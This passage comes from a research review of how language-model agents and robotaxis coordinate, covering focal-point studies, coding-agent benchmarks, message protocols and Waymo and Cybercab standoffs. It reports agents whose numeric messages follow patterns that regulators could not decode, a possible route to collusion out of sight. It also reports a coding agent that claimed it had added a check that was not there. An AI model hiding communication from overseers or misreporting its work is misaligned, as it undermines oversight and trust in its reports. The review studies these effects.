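*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on such questions. The human answers came from earlier experiments with about 50 participants each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main analysis used OpenAI's two GPT-oss models, three 70-billion-parameter Llama models (versions 3, 3.1 and 3.3) and two 72-billion-parameter Qwen models (versions 2 and 2.5). Additional tests used GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

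Their measure starts from the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, and multiplies it by the number of options, k:

k · Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of answers and nⱼ is the number that were option j. Random choice gives a score of about 1, and perfect agreement on one of five options gives a score of 5.

| | Amsterdam, asked to pick any option | Amsterdam, asked to match a partner | Nottingham, any option | Nottingham, match a partner |
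|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| **Llama models** | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| **Qwen models** | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

The models equalled or beat people in most of these comparisons, but their lead was largest without instructions to coordinate. People improved by 0.7 to 1 point when they had a partner to match, while the models improved by 0.3 at most. Much of the models' success therefore seems to come from giving similar answers anyway, and little from thinking about a partner. Models from one family also agreed more than a mixed group, which fell clearly behind people on the Nottingham questions.

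Some of the models' choices differed from people's. Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida. Models tended to take the first option, sometimes on the grounds that another model would do the same. The researchers shuffled the lists, so two agents that both took the first option could end up with different answers. From a list of five years, many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number, while people leaned towards 2000.

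Longer reasoning did not help here either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then took the first option. A simple instruction placing the model in Nottingham with a partner from the city worked better, raising agreement to the human level or above.

The models' agreement with one another did not extend to people. When the researchers pooled answers from people and GPT-oss-120B, the score for matching a partner was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. A company that tested its agents only against other models could miss this drop.

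Aharon and colleagues also tried a game with a conflict of interest, in which two players each privately assign the discs on a board to one player or the other. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. A GPT-oss model paired with recorded human choices reached a joint total of 60.8, compared with 51.5 for pairs of people. A simple program that gave each disc to the nearer player did better, with 65.6. Players can therefore use distance to agree on who gets a disc without exchanging messages, as long as one of them is clearly nearer.

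### Copies of one model

The most impressive agreement comes from *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), which simulated two to six robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid. Every robot ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged these rankings once. If two wanted the same goal, each separately named the robot that should have it, with no further messages.

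Copies of Gemma 4 E4B named the same robot in 96.6% of conflicts, and copies of Gemma 4 12B did so in 99.0%. Phi-4 14B, Ministral 3 8B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B also exceeded 90%. Agreement was 70.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 60.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, the latter not far above the 50% that two robots would reach by choosing at random. These are all small models that run on local machines, and the study included no leading commercial models.

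The robots had much more information than Alice and Bob. Each knew that its partners were copies of itself, and each could see the same distances. In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from the disputed goal and 5 from its alternative, while robot 2 is 4 steps from the disputed goal and 8 from its alternative. If robot 1 takes the disputed goal, the team needs 8 steps to finish. If robot 2 takes it, the team needs only 5. Agents that can do the arithmetic will agree on the second assignment without any convention, because it is better.

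This also gave the models an advantage over a fixed priority rule that assigns every disputed goal to the robot with the lowest number. That rule guarantees agreement but ignores the distances. Letting the models choose instead reduced the average time to finish for all seven models, by 0.3 to 2.8 steps.

Copies of a model can have more trouble when they need to act differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games, each against a copy of itself and without messages. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard equilibrium. Several small models did well when both players gained by matching, but Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different actions. Most of the small models scored near zero in chicken, the game that describes the narrow street.

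The two commercial models in that study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in nearly all the games, including those that required players to choose different actions. Identical programs with identical inputs could not reliably choose different actions, so the models probably used some difference in their prompts, such as being labelled Player 1 or Player 2. Agents from different companies may not have such labels when they meet. The researchers left both models out of their tests with larger teams because of the cost, and most small models did badly in those tests.

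Both studies tested Gemma 4 E4B. It agreed with its copies 96.6% of the time about which robot should take a goal, but scored −0.88 in a game where both players gain from matching but each gains more from a different option. The results differed because the robots shared one payoff and had a best answer to find, while each player in the game had an incentive to hold out for its own preferred option.

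### Separating the partner from the choice

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because they involve different partners and different choices. Hayler and colleagues collected programs written by the same five models for every game, which allows a cleaner test.

One of these games is a small card game with the same structure as Cat and Dog. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which by playing A or C, which earns 10 if the other player uses the same code. Playing B earns a safe 8. But here the labels suggest a code, with A for 1 and C for 2.

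| Game | Failures when one program plays both sides | Separate programs from the same model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Card game with suggestive labels** | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| **Narrow tunnel** | 7% | 20% | 17% |
| **Cat and Dog** | 0% | 37% | 51% |

The partner's identity made little difference when the labels suggested a single code. Without any such cue, separately written programs often failed to coordinate, even if the same model had written both.

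These averages combine very different results for different models. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2's programs always agreed with each other, as did Gemini 3 Pro's, but they failed in 63% and 57% of games, respectively, with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's programs failed in 83% of games with each other. Using the same model on both sides therefore helps with an arbitrary choice only if that model makes the same choice every time. A developer can check whether its own model does this, but it cannot arrange for a competitor's model to make the same choice.

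Telling an agent that its partner is a copy can make coordination worse. In Cat and Dog, this information reduced how often GPT-5.2 removed the wall from 75% to about 5% of the time. The model turned on the light regardless of the animal, so even a partner with identical habits could learn nothing from the light.

Agents from different developers can coordinate well when a clue is clear. In the game Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from its own hand to indicate a card in the other player's hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, paired with one another, won every game that required one kind of inference and 92% of those that combined two. Programs written in advance did badly because they sorted the cards and matched them by position instead of using the obvious resemblance between cards.

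So the disagreement is mostly resolved, but models can still differ in what they treat as a clear clue. Hayler and colleagues offered agents a choice between a lever that paid slightly more than the others and one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment, while Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs. In a version of the card game where the best code went against alphabetical order, failures between different models rose from 3% to 31%. On the narrow street, one car might decide by the slope and another by the distance to the nearest driveway.

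The coordination-friendly definition does not help when there is a good clue, and it can do harm. In the card game with suggestive labels, it lowered the average score between different models from 9.5 to 7.1, below the 8 points available from playing safe. Some programs abandoned the code that all of them would otherwise have shared, while others kept it.

### Numbers without an agreed meaning

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that meet repeatedly build a code of their own, using four two-player games that included the prisoner's dilemma and a version of chicken. The researchers told agents to communicate by writing ten numbers in each round, but gave the numbers no meaning. This is a message channel, since the agents send the numbers to inform, but no protocol defines how to read them. All the results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model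 that the researchers chose because it behaved most consistently in such games.

For comparison, other agents communicated in English, stayed silent, or wrote numbers without being asked to communicate. In another condition, a computer supplied random numbers. Each agent had a cooperative or a selfish personality, and the games lasted one round or ten.

The agents' numbers were far from random. On a scale where 1 means random, ordinary decimal messages in single-round games scored between 0.39 and 0.54, compared with about 0.96 when the model wrote numbers with no purpose. In a game where cooperating was always the better choice, 65% of the numbers were 5, which was also the payoff for cooperating. Over ten rounds, that share rose to 83%.

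A regular pattern did not mean that the agents coordinated better. Except between two cooperative agents, cooperation was generally lower in the last of ten rounds than in single-round games. However, the agents knew which round was the last and had less reason to cooperate in it, so this is a hard test of whether repetition helps. The researchers also compared the round-by-round changes in cooperation with those seen when agents could use English. The correlation was 0.49 when agents sent decimal numbers and 0.44 when they sent nothing, so the decimal messages added little.

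Banning agents from using ordinary language would not remove this channel. An outsider, such as a regulator checking whether two companies' pricing agents are colluding, could use a statistical test to show that the numbers are not random, but might not be able to tell how the agents use them. Even Buscemi and colleagues, who knew all the payoffs, could not work this out. A run of fives might be a signal, or it might only echo the largest number in the instructions.

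Detection would also be harder outside the laboratory. The researchers pooled 3,000 numbers for each single-round condition, whereas one encounter produces only 20. When agents wrote in hexadecimal, which uses the letters A to F as well as digits, their messages scored between 0.84 and 0.93 for randomness, much closer to the model's ordinary output. An investigator with access to the agents could test more directly by replacing one agent's numbers and checking whether the other acts differently.

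## Experiments with language-model agents that can exchange messages

Unlike the agents that exchanged only numbers, agents that can write to each other in plain English do not have to invent a code. How much the messages help depends on how much the agents have to agree on and how much work it then takes to carry out the agreement.

### When one word is enough

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) put four agents in a stag hunt. In this game, everyone does best if all the players hunt the stag together, but a player who hunts it without the others does worse than if they had hunted a hare alone. Groups of four different models never cooperated when they had to choose without communicating. When each agent could first send a single word, they cooperated 96.7% of the time. In groups of two pairs, with each pair from one model family, cooperation rose from 52.2% to 100%.

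This was only a pilot study, but it shows that different models can coordinate through very short messages. The game suits cheap talk because the players' interests coincide if they trust each other, one word can state the whole plan, and carrying it out takes a single choice.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested agents in a richer setting, removing their messages, memory or reasoning in separate tests. Removing messages reduced coordination the most for both models tested, Gemini and Gemma, but hardly changed general progress in the environment. The agents had used messages to agree on joint targets, who should act and when.

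### Fewer conflicts but no more successes

Software development requires agents to make more than a single choice. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time, and each message appeared automatically in the recipient's next prompt. Software then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features.

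Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded on 28% of tasks, whereas one GPT-5 agent that had to add both features succeeded on 48%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26% and 47%. Both models were among the leading ones when the benchmark appeared in January 2026. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The researchers repeated the tests without the message channel to measure its effect. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks either way. Across all five models, the average success rate was 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them, although some agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate.

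The messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same lines and Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, cannot combine the changes. When the researchers used Git alone, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. That advantage disappeared once they resolved the remaining conflicts with two simple tools, one that kept both versions of conflicting lines and a small model trained to clean up the result, so the messages had helped mostly by preventing conflicts that merging software could also resolve.

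Agents were better at dividing up lines of code than at agreeing on what the code should do. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 52% of other runs. Giving exact line numbers and file names also helped. In one failed run, however, the agents divided the file perfectly but never discussed which values their two pieces of code should use.

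### Separate requests in one project

The agents in CooperBench knew that they had a partner and that someone would merge their work. In the tests by Mediratta and colleagues, agents might not know either of these things. The tests use ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 tasks, each with two separate requests. In the 85 contradictory tasks, both requests change the same code, and one version must satisfy both, as with the sorting call. In the other 70, called complementary tasks, the two pieces of code must agree on a shared interface, as with the lookup function and its caller.

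Two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of these tasks, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. The table shows how often the final code satisfied both requests. Cost is the number of tokens used, weighted roughly by price and compared with the cost of one agent that had both requests. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
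|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent with both requests** | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| **Second agent starts from the first one's finished code** | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| **Four alternating turns** | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| **At the same time, unaware of each other** | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| **Aware of each other, no channel** | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| **Shared file, messages at any time** | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
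| **Shared file, with set checkpoints** | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| **Message store, messages at any time** | 30% | 1.61 | 69% | 1.32 |
| **Message store, with set checkpoints** | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |

The message store gave each agent its own inbox, while the shared file was a single running log. At a checkpoint, an agent had to announce its plans or changes and read its partner's before continuing.

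When Mediratta and colleagues let each parallel agent run the tests for its own contradictory request, 98% of the agents' separate solutions passed, but only 38% of the combined programs satisfied both requests. The failures were therefore not due to a lack of programming skill.

Merely telling an agent that another was at work made no statistically significant difference. With so few tasks, most of the differences between the channels could also be due to chance. The evidence is firmer for three models with downloadable weights (Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash), because they attempted all 155 tasks in two coding programs. On contradictory tasks, they averaged 60% with one agent, 19% with two unaware agents and at most 28% with a channel. On complementary tasks, they averaged 72% with one agent, 53% with two unaware agents and at most 66% with a channel.

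A message channel recovered about two thirds of the loss when the agents had to agree on an interface, but only about a fifth when they had to rewrite the same code. Claude's best results follow a similar pattern, at about two thirds and one third. Agents can settle an interface in a sentence and then each write their own part, but if they both rewrite the same function, the two versions still have to be merged, whatever the agents have agreed.

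Taking turns worked better than sending messages and usually cost less. The second agent found the finished code and built on it without receiving a message about the first one's request, which makes taking turns a form of implicit signalling. However, agents have to wait their turn, and with a hundred agents the last would have to wait for 99 others.

Agents also found the finished code easier to interpret than its change history. Claude agents removed most of their predecessor's latest work in 30% of handovers when they could look up who had changed what, compared with 15% when they could not. Transcripts suggest that agents with the history often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at the task they had been given. Without it, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it.

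### Two rewrites of one function

One of the contradictory tasks concerns Ansible, a program for managing computers automatically. Its "isidentifier" function checks whether text is a valid variable name. Request A was to make the check consistent across Python versions by rejecting accented letters and the reserved words True, False and None. Request B was to add an option to accept dotted names such as "foo.bar" if each part was valid.

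Two Claude agents worked on these requests without knowing about each other. A's agent replaced the function's body with stricter rules and left out the option. B's agent added the option but kept the old rules. Each version passed its own tests, but Git reported a conflict because both agents had changed the same lines. Applying the changes one after the other also failed, and so did a small model trained to reconcile them.

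The correct function takes only a few lines. If the option is on, it splits the name at the dots and applies A's stricter rules to each part. Claude wrote such a function when one agent had both requests, and also in all eight versions of turn-taking. Agents working in parallel failed with every kind of channel, even when each also received the other's request word for word.

Agents did better on a complementary task in Vuls, a security scanner. One agent had to make the program recognise a type of network switch, and the other had to choose software labels based on the recognised device. When neither knew about the other, the second agent wrote its own code to recognise the switch, and their edits conflicted. When the agents knew about each other, the combined program passed, whether or not they could exchange messages.

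### Unread messages and unkept agreements

The message logs show how the channels failed. Claude agents sent messages in both directions in 94% of runs, usually before they started editing. But they checked for replies mainly at the start and end of their work. About a third of messages went unread, and recipients read only about a fifth before their first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished.

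The agents are using a working channel poorly. Better delivery might fix some of this, but delivery cannot be the whole problem, because CooperBench put every message into the recipient's next prompt and still found that agents succeeded no more often.

On contradictory tasks in ParallACT, 88% of the agents' conversations covered the code in dispute, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. Yet 61% of the runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict. Some pairs agreed on a design but not on who would write it, and both agents then wrote it into the same function, with small differences in wording or layout. Other pairs didn't settle who would do the merging, and each agent left it to its partner.

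Failures to act on messages were also common in CooperBench. The researchers read 50 failed runs closely and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong expectations of the partner** | 42% | One agent announced where it would insert a list of filters, and the other carried on as if that code would not exist |
| **Broken commitments** | 32% | An agent promised to add a check at particular lines and reported it done, but the merged code did not contain it |
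| **Poor communication** | 26% | One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and received no answer |

In about three quarters of these failures, the main problem was not the exchange of messages. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. Developers teach models to distrust claims they cannot check, but an agent working on a separate copy has to rely on its partner's reports. They did not test this explanation. They recommend that agents paste in the exact function definition they have agreed on, so that the partner has something to check.

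Mediratta and colleagues also tried giving each agent its partner's request along with the channel. Success on contradictory tasks rose to 56%, close to the 62% for one agent with both requests, at 2.74 times the cost. The agents named one of them as the owner of the disputed code in 85% of these conversations. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one, and conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth.

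The improvement might come partly from a clearer goal or from the chance to wait for an answer, and not only from the agents knowing each other's task. Unlike in ordinary messaging, the instructions in this test stated that both requests had to work after the merge, and they gave the agents a command for waiting up to 90 seconds for a message. In 15% of these runs, one agent did all the work while the other withdrew, which resolved the conflict but meant the agents no longer worked in parallel.

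### A complete message, delivered in time

Agents do much better when they receive an accurate message before they start. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) studied changes that merge without conflict but still break the program. In its example, one agent speeds up a shop's price lookup by keeping a copy of each price, and makes the existing update function delete the copy whenever it changes a price. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. When someone uses this function to cut a price from 100 to 80, the lookup still returns 100. Git reports no conflict because the agents edited different lines.

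For their main test, the researchers took 12 functions from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A script renamed each function, added a required input or changed the type of its result, while GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short description of the change before it started, 89 of another 108 runs (82%) succeeded.

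These are the best conditions for a message. Software generated the description from a finished change, so it was complete and correct, and the agent only had to follow it. Real agents would have to describe plans that were still changing. The result still shows that a model can act on a message when nothing is left to negotiate.

Such failures may be rare in finished projects. When agents redid 417 pairs of real Django changes, only one of 834 runs produced a new failure in the combined code. An earlier count was much higher because the researchers ran more tests on the combined code than on each part alone, and so blamed the combination for faults that one part already had. Developers had reviewed the original changes before accepting them and may have removed the clashes. Xia and colleagues therefore do not treat either figure as an estimate of how often parallel agents clash in everyday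 work. ParallACT's results cannot be used to estimate this rate either, because its designers selected tasks that require coordination.

### Records that everyone can see

Agents can also coordinate through a shared record of who is working on what, without addressing one another. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) tested his own tool, grite, which stores such records in the project's Git repository. An agent can claim a task for a limited time and mark it as finished. If the agent crashes, its claim expires. Each entry has a fixed type, and in the fullest version agents consult the records before choosing a task. This makes grite a small explicit protocol, although its entries are more like traces of work than conversation.

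Sarkar simulated 32 agents choosing from a common list of tasks:

| | Finished work that repeated a completed task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No coordination** | 78% | 410 | 2.3 |
| **Claims only** | 64% | 138 | 3.8 |
| **Claims and a shared record of finished tasks** | 0% | 48 | 8.0 |

Claims alone helped, but they could not stop an agent from redoing a task after its first owner had finished and released it. Sarkar concludes that agents need both claims and shared records. His tests support the need for records, but they don't show that claims are also necessary, because he never tried records alone. Claims probably add something, since without them two agents could start the same unfinished task at once.

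These agents were simple scripts, not language models, and the tasks contained no code. The script made them skip finished tasks, so the fall to zero was almost guaranteed. A language model might ignore the record, as Claude agents ignored their messages, and grite cannot force an agent to respect a claim. But a claim does settle who owns the disputed code, which the agents in ParallACT often left open.

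Newer models seem willing to use a shared space without being told to. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave groups of five agents an optional message board and no information about one another. Models that were better at the task on their own generally posted more. Among OpenAI's models, the average ranged from no messages per run for Luna to about 35 for Astra. Judging by the unread messages in ParallACT, whether agents read the board in time matters more than how much they post.

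### Typed messages and agent protocols

The coding agents above exchanged free text, so their results do not directly test A2A. The results are still relevant because A2A also leaves the receiving model to interpret free text.

The benchmark *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares free text with structured messages. It splits the evidence for a question between two agents that have to find the answer together. The agents either talk freely or use separate message types for requesting information, sharing evidence and giving a final answer. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the words of their answer match those of the correct one.

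| Model | Score, free text | Score, typed messages | Tokens, free text | Tokens, typed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 26.1 | 33.5 | 1,261 | 530 |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 43.4 | 49.7 | 567 | 155 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 50.9 | 55.5 | 589 | 324 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 54.4 | 55.2 | 716 | 208 |
| **Qwen-Plus** | 55.8 | 59.2 | 382 | 161 |

Typed messages shortened the conversations by 45% to 73% and raised every model's score, though only slightly for DeepSeek. The models tested were small or older, and the two weakest gained the most, so leading models might gain less.

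The effect was greater when five agents with private calendars had to agree on a meeting time. They succeeded in 2% to 40% of cases, depending on the model, when they negotiated freely with an organised memory of earlier proposals, and in 42% to 64% when they also had a protocol. In this task, the protocol also required agents to search broadly, propose times and then vote. Chu and colleagues did not test the message types and the procedure separately, so the vote may account for most of the improvement, and A2A has no such procedure. Each group of agents also ran on a single model and followed a format designed for the task, so the experiment did not test agents from different developers.

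*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) ran the same teams of agents over A2A and three rival protocols, ACP, ANP and Agora. On questions about documents, teams using A2A completed an average of 9.3 tasks, compared with 5.3 to 7.3 for the others. In a test of handling many requests, ACP was fastest at 40 minutes, A2A was only slightly slower, and Agora took 55 minutes.

In the document test, a planner had already decided each agent's role and the path of the messages, and in the other test a coordinator distributed the requests, so the agents never had to settle who would do what. The differences reflect how each protocol handles connections, retries and delays. *The Cost of a Hop* (2026) also measures the overhead of delivering a message by A2A or a competitor called NLIP, and *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (2026) compares MCP, A2A and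 a mixture of the two on 30 standard queries. None of the three compares A2A with plain free text on a task where two agents try to change the same thing.

Binding agreements address broken promises more directly. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) found that neither people nor language-model agents naturally used messages to form joint commitments and check them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) let self-interested agents write contracts while they moved around a board and traded resources. Agents cooperated more with contracts than with ordinary trading, and contracts that could be turned into computer programs worked best. These contracts resemble the public commitments that Singh proposed in the 1990s, except that a program can carry out the terms. According to the 2026 paper, they may do worse in changeable conditions, where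 nobody can foresee every outcome.

Developers can also rule out some failures before any agent starts. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes a language for specifying who sends which message to whom, and in what order. Software turns this overall plan into a program for each agent, and the method guarantees that these programs cannot deadlock, however unpredictable the models' answers are. The guarantee covers the order of the messages but not whether their content is right. The method also requires a single overall plan, which developers have no reason to write if they do not know that their agents will meet.

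## Incidents in which driverless cars failed to settle who goes first

Robotaxis from rival companies meet on public streets with no shared plan for the encounter. Videos show some of these encounters going wrong, as well as some between cars from the same company. Driverless cars had similar trouble with human drivers earlier. Companies rarely publish what their software was doing during these incidents, so much of what people say about the causes is inference.

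### How creeping entered the software

In 2009, a Google test car got stuck at a four-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop and then take turns. The car waited for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage. Richtel and Dougherty (2015) reported the incident in the New York Times article *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*. Their two-sentence account, which The Week quoted, does not include how long the car waited.

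By October 2011, Google's car could signal that it intended to take its turn. *IROS gets earful on Google's self-driving cars* (Owano, 2011) describes a conference talk in which the company's engineers explained that the car first yields according to the rules of the road. If other drivers do not yield in return, it "advances a bit" to show its intention. Chris Urmson, the project's technical lead, said the car could not drive in the real world without such behaviour. His comment suggests that the engineers added it in response to failures like the one in 2009.

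Google later made its cars less cautious in general. Urmson said in July 2015 that they were "a little more cautious than they need to be" (Groden, 2015, *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you*). Human drivers had rear-ended a Google car in 12 of the cars' 16 minor accidents, and Groden suggests the cars' caution may have contributed.

Creeping forward did not always settle who went first. A cyclist whose account appeared in The Robot Report reached a junction just after a Google car and balanced on his bike without putting a foot down. The car had priority but waited for several seconds. When it inched forward, he rocked his handlebars to stay upright, and it stopped again. This happened repeatedly. The cyclist thought the car's sensors had detected the rocking, and the software may have interpreted it as the start of a move into the junction.

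The 2016 collision with a bus is better documented because Google filed an accident report. According to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*, a Google Lexus had to move left within a wide lane to get around an obstruction. It was travelling at 2 mph when its front corner struck the side of a bus going 15 mph. Urmson said the software had tracked the bus and predicted that it would slow down. The test driver assumed the same and did not take control. Urmson also believed the Lexus had started to move before the bus began to pass. Even if he was right, Google's records could not show whether the bus driver noticed the movement or took it as a claim to the space.

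Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has continued to make its cars more assertive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports the company's argument that cars that are too passive become disruptive. It also describes a Waymo that pulled away from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. This habit may get a robotaxi through a junction full of human drivers, but two robotaxis that share it could both set off at once.

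### Waymo meets Waymo

DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a TikTok clip resembling the narrow-street example. Two Waymos meet head-on where there is room for only one, and both hesitate and repeatedly try to edge past each other. The uploader called the clip "10 minutes of amusement". The clip shows that the cars took a long time to resolve the standoff, but not what either car's software predicted about the other.

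A clip from 15 November 2024 shows a more complicated blockage. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, describes two Waymos stuck behind an Amazon van. A third, coming the other way, had stopped, apparently while trying to pass the van, and a fourth was stuck behind the third. For either side to back up, at least two cars would have had to move. Zhou also mentions six Waymos that blocked a freeway on-ramp in April 2024. Drivers had to move traffic cones to get past them, so those cars may have been stopped by the cones rather than by one another.

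The best-known case is the least certain example of a standoff. On 6 December 2025, a TikTok user filmed three stationary Waymos on a dead-end street in San Francisco. James Conrad, writing for the local website Broke-Ass Stuart, reports that one was pointing uphill, another was stuck partway through a three-point turn, and a third could not get downhill and was blocking a driveway. People in the video called it a standoff, but Zhou points out that the footage shows only the aftermath.

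Waymo told Zhou that two unoccupied cars had "made minor contact at a low speed" during a multi-point turn. The company said it was still looking into the incident, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. The third car appeared to have stopped when it sensed the other two, according to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025).

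All three cars could have been stuck because two of them stopped after colliding. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* reports that when a Waymo detects an abnormal force, it comes to a controlled stop while remote staff review its sensor data. The two cars that touched would then have stayed where they were, blocking the third. The contact might still have resulted from a failure to coordinate, for example if one car kept moving while the other was turning. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told Zhou that the incident exposed a weakness in how driverless cars handle one another. He may be right, but the video starts too late to test his explanation, and Waymo did not say in its statement which car was moving.

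### Does identical software explain the deadlocks?

In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) start from news reports of Waymo-style deadlocks. They attribute the deadlocks to the mirror-image problem described earlier, because cars from one company run identical strategies. On a real street, however, one car is usually a little closer to the gap or has more room behind it. The news reports don't show whether the software ignored these differences or the two cars measured them differently.

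In the paper's simulations, two cars met in a corridor with one side path, so one had to pull in while the other passed. When both followed a rule that the car nearer the disputed space goes first, they succeeded in 76 of 100 runs. The failures happened when the distances were nearly equal and sensor noise or delay led the cars to different conclusions about which was nearer. When one car used the rule and the other always took the same role, they succeeded in 48% to 65% of runs, depending on the role and which car used the rule. When both cars had fixed roles, they succeeded in every run if the roles were compatible and in none if they clashed.

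Qi and colleagues propose that each car keep both outcomes open. Its software stores a number whose sign represents its role, positive for one and negative for the other, and starts with a random bias. The car estimates the other car's number from its movement and shifts its own towards the opposite sign. Values near zero are unstable, so a small difference between the cars grows until they take different roles. This method succeeded in all 100 runs of every pairing, including with fixed-role and rule-following partners, without messages between the cars.

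The simulation is strong evidence that movement alone can resolve some standoffs, but it made the task easier by giving each car the other's destination and giving both the same list of acceptable outcomes. With more than two cars, the method no longer guarantees that they will take compatible roles.

### Three companies in Austin

In October 2026, three driverless cars got stuck in a standoff in Austin, which Herger reported on 26 October with a bystander's video. A day later, a user of the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 posted the fullest written account, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). It describes a Waymo and a Zoox meeting head-on in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, with a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi model, also stuck there.

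According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of its way. The Cybercab went back and forth several times without clearing the jam. If this description is accurate, the Waymo and the Cybercab had chosen compatible roles, one going and the other yielding. The Zoox may have been in the way, or the Cybercab may have had too little room behind it. Neither report includes a company's explanation or an account of how the standoff ended.

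A second Austin case followed in early November. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on a Cybercab passenger's photographs and posts. He wrote that a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with his car, just as another Waymo came up behind. The photographs show the Cybercab boxed in, but the only evidence for the wrong turn is his account. If he was right, the encounter began with a lane error, and no convention about who goes first would have prevented it. The Cybercab could not back up unless the Waymo behind it backed up first.

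In February 2026, an influencer posted a video of a Tesla robotaxi swerving to avoid a Waymo that appeared to cross the yellow line as it turned onto the road. Shaikh (2026) reports in *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* that Waymo had not yet replied to a request for comment. The Tesla's software seems to have reacted to the Waymo's movement early enough to avoid a collision, without needing information about why the Waymo was there.

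It is unclear whether the companies' cars in Austin could have exchanged messages. The post on 凤凰网 states that robotaxis cannot communicate or coordinate with other brands in any form, but gives no source. The cars' behaviour is consistent with this, although cars that could exchange messages might also have got stuck. The companies do share some information after crashes, through reports they must file and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, publishes. These reports may help engineers learn from a collision, but they can't help two waiting cars settle which goes first.

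### When the remote staff fell behind

A robotaxi that cannot handle a situation can request help from a person. Waymo calls these people "fleet response" agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). InsideEVs explains that they give the car guidance but can't steer it directly. If guidance fails, Waymo may send somebody to move the car. According to Shaikh, the company's safety chief told a Senate hearing that some of these agents work in the Philippines.

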